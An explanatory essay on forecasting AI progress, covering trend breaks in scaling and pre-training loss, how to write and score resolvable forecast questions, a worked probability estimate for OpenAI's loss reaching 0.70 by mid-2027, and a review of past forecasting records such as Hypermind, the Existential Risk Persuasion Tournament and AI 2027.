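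A long streak should outweigh a sign of plateau when the forecast is about the loss of a planned run, the developer has tested the recipe at smaller sizes, and the run uses at most a few hundred times as much compute as the largest of those tests. Under these conditions, a press report or a disappointing product should hardly change the forecast, but a measured loss well above the predicted one should change it a great deal.

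In a forecast of one company's progress over the next year or two, a sign of plateau should usually outweigh the streak if it comes from people who can see the relevant figures. A company that has decided not to train a larger model can predict its next loss better than someone extrapolating a curve. The sign also deserves more weight if it comes with a cause that gets worse with scale, rather than a bug that the developer has since fixed. For example, if a company had to repeat its data ten times in its largest run, that would be a reason to doubt the next run even if the last one had matched the loss its curve predicted.

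When neither the streak nor the sign of a plateau settles the question, the forecaster has to combine them. For loss to fall next year, the scaling law has to keep holding and the company has to decide to train a larger or better model. If the law has a 90% chance of holding and there is a 60% chance that the company will train such a model, the chance of a fall by that route is 54%. Raising confidence in the law to 99% would only increase this to 59%. After a long streak, better information about the company's plans therefore improves the forecast more than further confirmation of the law.

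### Breaks upward

The same tools apply when a trend speeds up, though people use them less often for this. Farmer and Lafond mention studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so Moore's law may be a fair approximation only over about 50 years or less. A forecaster who considers only that a trend might slow down will, on average, predict too little progress.

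METR acknowledged this possibility in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025. Using aggressive assumptions, it extrapolated how the length of tasks AI can complete would grow over the next six months, and judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held. But it could not rule out a significant trend break, for instance from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute. METR later estimated that the fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss steepened in February 2026, within those six months.

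Reports of acceleration need the same scrutiny as reports of a plateau. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours. The estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, was about 6 hours, and many people took the doubling as a sign that progress was speeding up. But the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the result on its own was compatible with no improvement over GPT-5.2. An estimate this noisy has a likelihood ratio not much above 1 in favor of acceleration.

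METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace was better evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their expectations are unlikely to have biased the result. thezvi adds that someone looking only at public models could still have argued for a single jump with no lasting change in pace. Including the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders may therefore notice an upward break months late, just as they had to wait until November 2026 to see how flat OpenAI's loss had been.

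A chart's scale can also create a false break. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses four measures of capability and takes the logarithm of METR's task lengths. Without the logarithm, growth at a constant percentage rate would look like an acceleration. A break that appears in several measures is more convincing than one in a single measure, though the measures aren't independent if they cover the same models.

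Some forecasts of an upward break are not based on a trend. In OpenAI's post on perplexity, Pachocki writes that deep-learning research "could conceivably" see an avalanche of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, like the one OpenAI's models had just produced in mathematics. He points to simple insights that the field had missed for years. He knows far more about OpenAI's research than outsiders do, but his forecast is tentative, and the sudden advance in mathematics is only one precedent. His view is a reason to give an upward break more than a token probability, but not to make it the central forecast.

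A forecaster can include both upward and downward breaks in one calculation. The frontier of Epoch AI's capability index has risen by about 14 points a year. If there is an 8% chance of a downward break to 6 points a year, the old pace of models without reasoning, and an 8% chance of an upward break to 28, the expected gain is 14.5 points a year. Including only the downward break would lower that to 13.4.

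Suppose the index doesn't move for a year, and that the chance of such a year is 60% after a downward break, 10% on an unbroken trend and 2% after an upward break. The probability of a downward break then rises from 8% to 36%, but an unbroken trend is still more likely, at 63%. The expected gain for the following year falls to about 11 points, still well above zero. If the index instead gained 28 points, and the chances for upward and downward breaks were swapped, the expected gain would rise to about 19 points.

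## Writing a forecast that can be scored

The forecast "scaling will hit a wall" is too vague to score. It has no date, and "wall" could refer to loss, benchmark scores or profits. Two years later, the forecaster and a critic can each interpret it in a way that makes them right, as happened with several of the slowdown predictions made between 2022 and 2025.

Here is a question on the same subject that has a definite answer:

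> By 30 June 2027, will OpenAI report a base model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 or lower on the held-out code used for its November 2026 chart?

The wording specifies the quantity, the test set, the deadline and the source that will decide the outcome. The threshold is the upper end of the range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities. The deadline falls between the dates that METR's faster and slower rates imply, around February 2027 and spring 2028. If the deadline were the end of 2028, the answer would be yes at either rate, so the result would do little to show which rate was right.

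### Ruling on disputes in advance

People can disagree about how to score a forecast even when the question specifies a number and a date. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reviewed predictions of the best AI score by 30 June 2023 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The answer was 69.6%. A commenter pointed out that GPT-4 had since scored 84.3% with a tool for running code, and saw nothing in the question on the forecasting site Metaculus that ruled this out. According to a reply, the rule against calculators was in a comment under a different Metaculus question. The rule matters because a model that can run code can solve some problems by trying a thousand possible answers.

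Another rule, on training data, affected the 2023 answer itself. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the paper with the 69.6% result, also included a method that improved performance by about 10%, but that method didn't count because it used excluded data.

For the question about OpenAI's loss, the forecaster could settle the likely disputes like this:

| What might happen | Ruling |
|---|---|
| OpenAI gives the loss to only two decimals | The printed figure counts, so 0.70 means yes |
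| The model is unreleased | It counts if OpenAI publishes its loss |
| OpenAI changes its tokenizer or its unit | The figure counts only if OpenAI also publishes a conversion |
| OpenAI switches to a different test set | Only figures for the old one count |
| Another company reaches 0.70 on OpenAI's data | It doesn't count |
| OpenAI corrects a figure after the deadline | Corrections count for 30 days |
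| OpenAI publishes no new figure that counts | The question is void |

The unit in which companies report loss could change. When Microsoft reported the loss of MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's code, its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that companies might need to switch to bits per byte because their tokenizers differ (quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Results can also be corrected late. Epoch AI edited *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* after publication, raising the year's best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, from 66.3% to 72.6%.

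The ruling on whether unreleased models count makes the largest difference to the forecast. The best released model on OpenAI's chart is GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. If only released models counted, the forecast at the slower rate would reach 0.70 in August 2029 instead of spring 2028.

Under the last row, the question is void if OpenAI stops publishing, which keeps the forecast about loss. Counting silence as a no would make it partly a forecast of OpenAI's communications policy. Voiding is still imperfect, because OpenAI may be more willing to publish some results than others. A separate forecast of whether OpenAI will publish anything makes this possible bias visible.

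Publication is itself hard to predict. In late November 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* argued that Anthropic would probably have to wait until 14 December to release its pre-training losses, because of legal restrictions after a stock-market flotation. Kaplan published them on 4 December.

Some people may also know the answer long before the deadline. A participant in two 2022 forecasting contests wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's review that he had skipped the questions on MMLU, the exam benchmark, because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. OpenAI's staff may already know of a base model below 0.70.

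### Working the question through

OpenAI published the latest value, 0.732, for an unreleased internal model on 22 November 2026, 220 days (0.60 years) before the deadline. At the slower of the two rates that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimated, 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by 0.013 to 0.719 by then. At the faster rate, 0.156 a year, it would fall by 0.094 to 0.638.

The loss has to fall by 0.053 a year to reach 0.70 by the deadline. That is 2.4 times the slower rate but only about a third of the faster one, so the answer would still be yes even if much of the 2026 acceleration faded.

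Loss doesn't fall smoothly, however. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud, OpenAI's model from about March 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra. At that pace there may be time for only one new large base model before July 2027, and a delay of a few weeks could change the outcome. A reasonable forecaster might therefore put the chance of a yes at 90% if the faster rate continues, and at 10% if the slower rate does, since one run could go unusually well.

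The next step is to weight the two rates. gw's argument that OpenAI spent a two-year backlog in 2026 favours the slower one. OpenAI's report that AI has begun to contribute to the design of its models favours the faster one, as does the fact that a third of that rate would be enough. Suppose the forecaster puts 60% on the faster rate:

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.58

This assumes that OpenAI is trying to lower its loss as fast as it can. It may deliberately hold back, and the threshold in this question makes that more relevant than usual. If developers adopted Pachocki's proposal for common limits, just above the range from 0.68 to 0.70 would be a natural place for the first one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he hopes the field can agree on such limits. But seven months is a short time to negotiate one, and a public call for restraint isn't a plan. Anthropic's filing for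 its flotation states that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. With a 20% chance that OpenAI deliberately stays above 0.70 until July, the probability of a yes becomes

0.58 × 0.80 = 0.46

The forecast is a 46% chance that OpenAI reports a loss of 0.70 or lower, provided it publishes a new figure. If there is a 75% chance that it publishes, whatever the result, the overall chance is about 35%. Someone who counts no publication as a no should forecast 35%.

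The forecaster should also give an interval for the lowest loss OpenAI will have published by the deadline. Suppose the outcomes at each rate follow a bell curve wide enough to match the 90% and 10% chances. Suppose also that if the company holds back, its lowest published loss is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.70 and 0.732. The middle 80% of outcomes then runs from 0.60 to 0.73, with a median of about 0.70. The top of the interval is close to today's value because OpenAI can't take back a loss it has already reported.

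Changing the weights moves the probability a lot:

| Weight on the faster rate | 10% chance of holding back | 20% chance | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 34% | 25% |
| 60% | 52% | 46% | 35% |
| 80% | 67% | 59% | 44% |

With a 20% chance of holding back, each 10 points of weight on the faster rate adds about 6 points to the forecast. Two people who disagree can use the table to see whether they differ about research or about the chance of holding back. The two inputs aren't fully independent, since a limit matters only to a company that would otherwise cross it. But if the chance of holding back is 25% at the faster rate and 5% at the slower one, the forecast drops only to 44%.

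### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. Lower is better. For a forecast of 46%, it is

(0.46 − 1)² = 0.29 for a yes, and (0.46 − 0)² = 0.21 for a no.

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

−ln 0.46 = 0.78 for a yes, and −ln 0.54 = 0.62 for a no.

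The logarithmic score applies the formula for pre-training loss to a person's forecast. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. If someone gives a 95% chance of yes and the answer is no, they get a Brier score of 0.90 and a logarithmic score of 3.0. At 99.9%, the Brier score rises only to 1.0, but the logarithmic score more than doubles, to 6.9. At 100%, the logarithmic score is infinite.

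Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 46% chance and says so expects a Brier score of 0.248. The same person would expect a worse score, 0.306, if they claimed 70% to sound bolder.

Judging whether 46% was a good forecast takes dozens of scored questions rather than one outcome, preferably questions that don't all depend on the same training run. Intervals need a similar check. About 80% of a forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the result.

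### How forecasters have done on AI capability

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned the best-known early test in August 2021. He paid forecasters on Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. On MATH, one of the four, the best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022 and 52% in 2025, and Steinhardt found even that predicted pace surprisingly fast. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% in mid-2022. Progress was slower than predicted on only one benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures.

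Some of the error came from the platform, which limited how wide a forecast could be. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in*, one participant estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result without this limit. He thought the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile.

Some forecasters did better in the next round. In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, and he judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5% against GPT-4's score of 86.4%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

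In 2022, Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared AI experts with superforecasters, generalists with strong records on other subjects. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, and models passed that a year early. The superforecasters raised their forecasts after learning of Minerva, but not by enough. Steinhardt reviewed the forecasts before the 2024 results were in, so he used Metaculus forecasts from August 2023 instead. According to these, MATH had a 25% chance of ending above the superforecasters' revised 95th percentile, and MMLU had a 50% chance. For the experts' 95th percentiles, the chances were 15% and 30%. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, each chance would have been about 5%, so both groups were probably too cautious, the superforecasters more so.

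The results were different for 2025. Epoch AI's review of a survey that asked for predictions about that year found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. It was 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which grew out of the same line of work as the tournament, runs larger panels of experts and superforecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Most of the panels' forecasts haven't resolved yet, so this assessment is preliminary.

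| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021: MATH in June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, 2021: MATH in June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| Hypermind, July 2022: MMLU in June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| 2025 survey: FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| 2025 survey: OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| 2025 survey: Cybench | 62% | 82% |

### AI 2027 and the gap between benchmarks and work

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, looks too slow or much too fast depending on the measure. METR's investigation found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace by October 2026, which thezvi puts several months ahead of the scenario. Other forecasters had expected less, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who, according to thezvi, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

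Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reaches the opposite verdict by looking at the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. On real work inside the companies, that length was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's task lengths are 41 times higher than Google's figure and 33 times higher than OpenAI's. The task lengths in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times too high by this standard.

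The comparison is somewhat unfair to the scenario. *AI 2027* used METR's scale, which measures how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam acknowledges that the scenario anticipated that real work would look different. METR had estimated that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. Strict grading would use METR's scale. But the difference in speed explains at most a factor of ten, and many readers took the scenario as a forecast of what AI would do at work, which Naam's figures test better.

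If task lengths double every four months, a constant 33-fold gap delays the forecast dates by about five doublings, or 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make the delay grow. His evidence for the widening covers only one company from June to October 2026, so the size of the gap is better established than its trend.

### Which correction the record justifies

Forecasters who respond to the early results by adding speed to their best guesses can make their forecasts worse, as the 2025 survey shows. On OSWorld, where scores started at 24.5%, the actual gain was about 1.35 times the predicted gain. Multiplying every predicted gain by 1.35 would have raised the FrontierMath forecast from 40% to 53% and increased its error from less than 1 point to about 13. It would also have worsened the forecasts for the length of real tasks, which were already far too high.

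The apparent direction of past errors also depends on which questions people remember. MATH became a famous example because the forecasts missed so badly. An earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions had found weak evidence that its forecasters expected too much progress.

The record better supports wider intervals, particularly on the high side when a benchmark is new and scores are low. Minerva raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50% in one step, and a forecaster who extends a smooth trend will rarely allow for such a jump. Steinhardt believes his forecasts held up better than the tournament experts' partly because he had practised calibration. His median for MATH in 2024 was about the same as theirs, but his 95th percentile was higher, at a score of 97.5% rather than 95%.

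Forecasters should also check what existing systems can already do, which would have shown that Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was too low. But for questions about real work, they should usually adjust benchmark results downward.

The forecast of OpenAI's loss already accounts for the 2026 speed-up by giving the faster rate a 60% weight. Raising the predicted rate again because forecasters underestimated progress in 2021 would count the speed-up twice. Those earlier forecasts were also about MATH scores, and there is no comparable record of human forecasts for loss on a fixed text.

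Writing down the reasons for a forecast makes later corrections more precise. Steinhardt had published his, so he could see that he had identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH but forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. If OpenAI reports 0.69 in May 2027, a forecaster who wrote down the weights can check whether the faster rate continued or whether, for example, the company just trained on more code. In the second case, the forecast would score well, but the score would be little evidence that the 60% weight was right.
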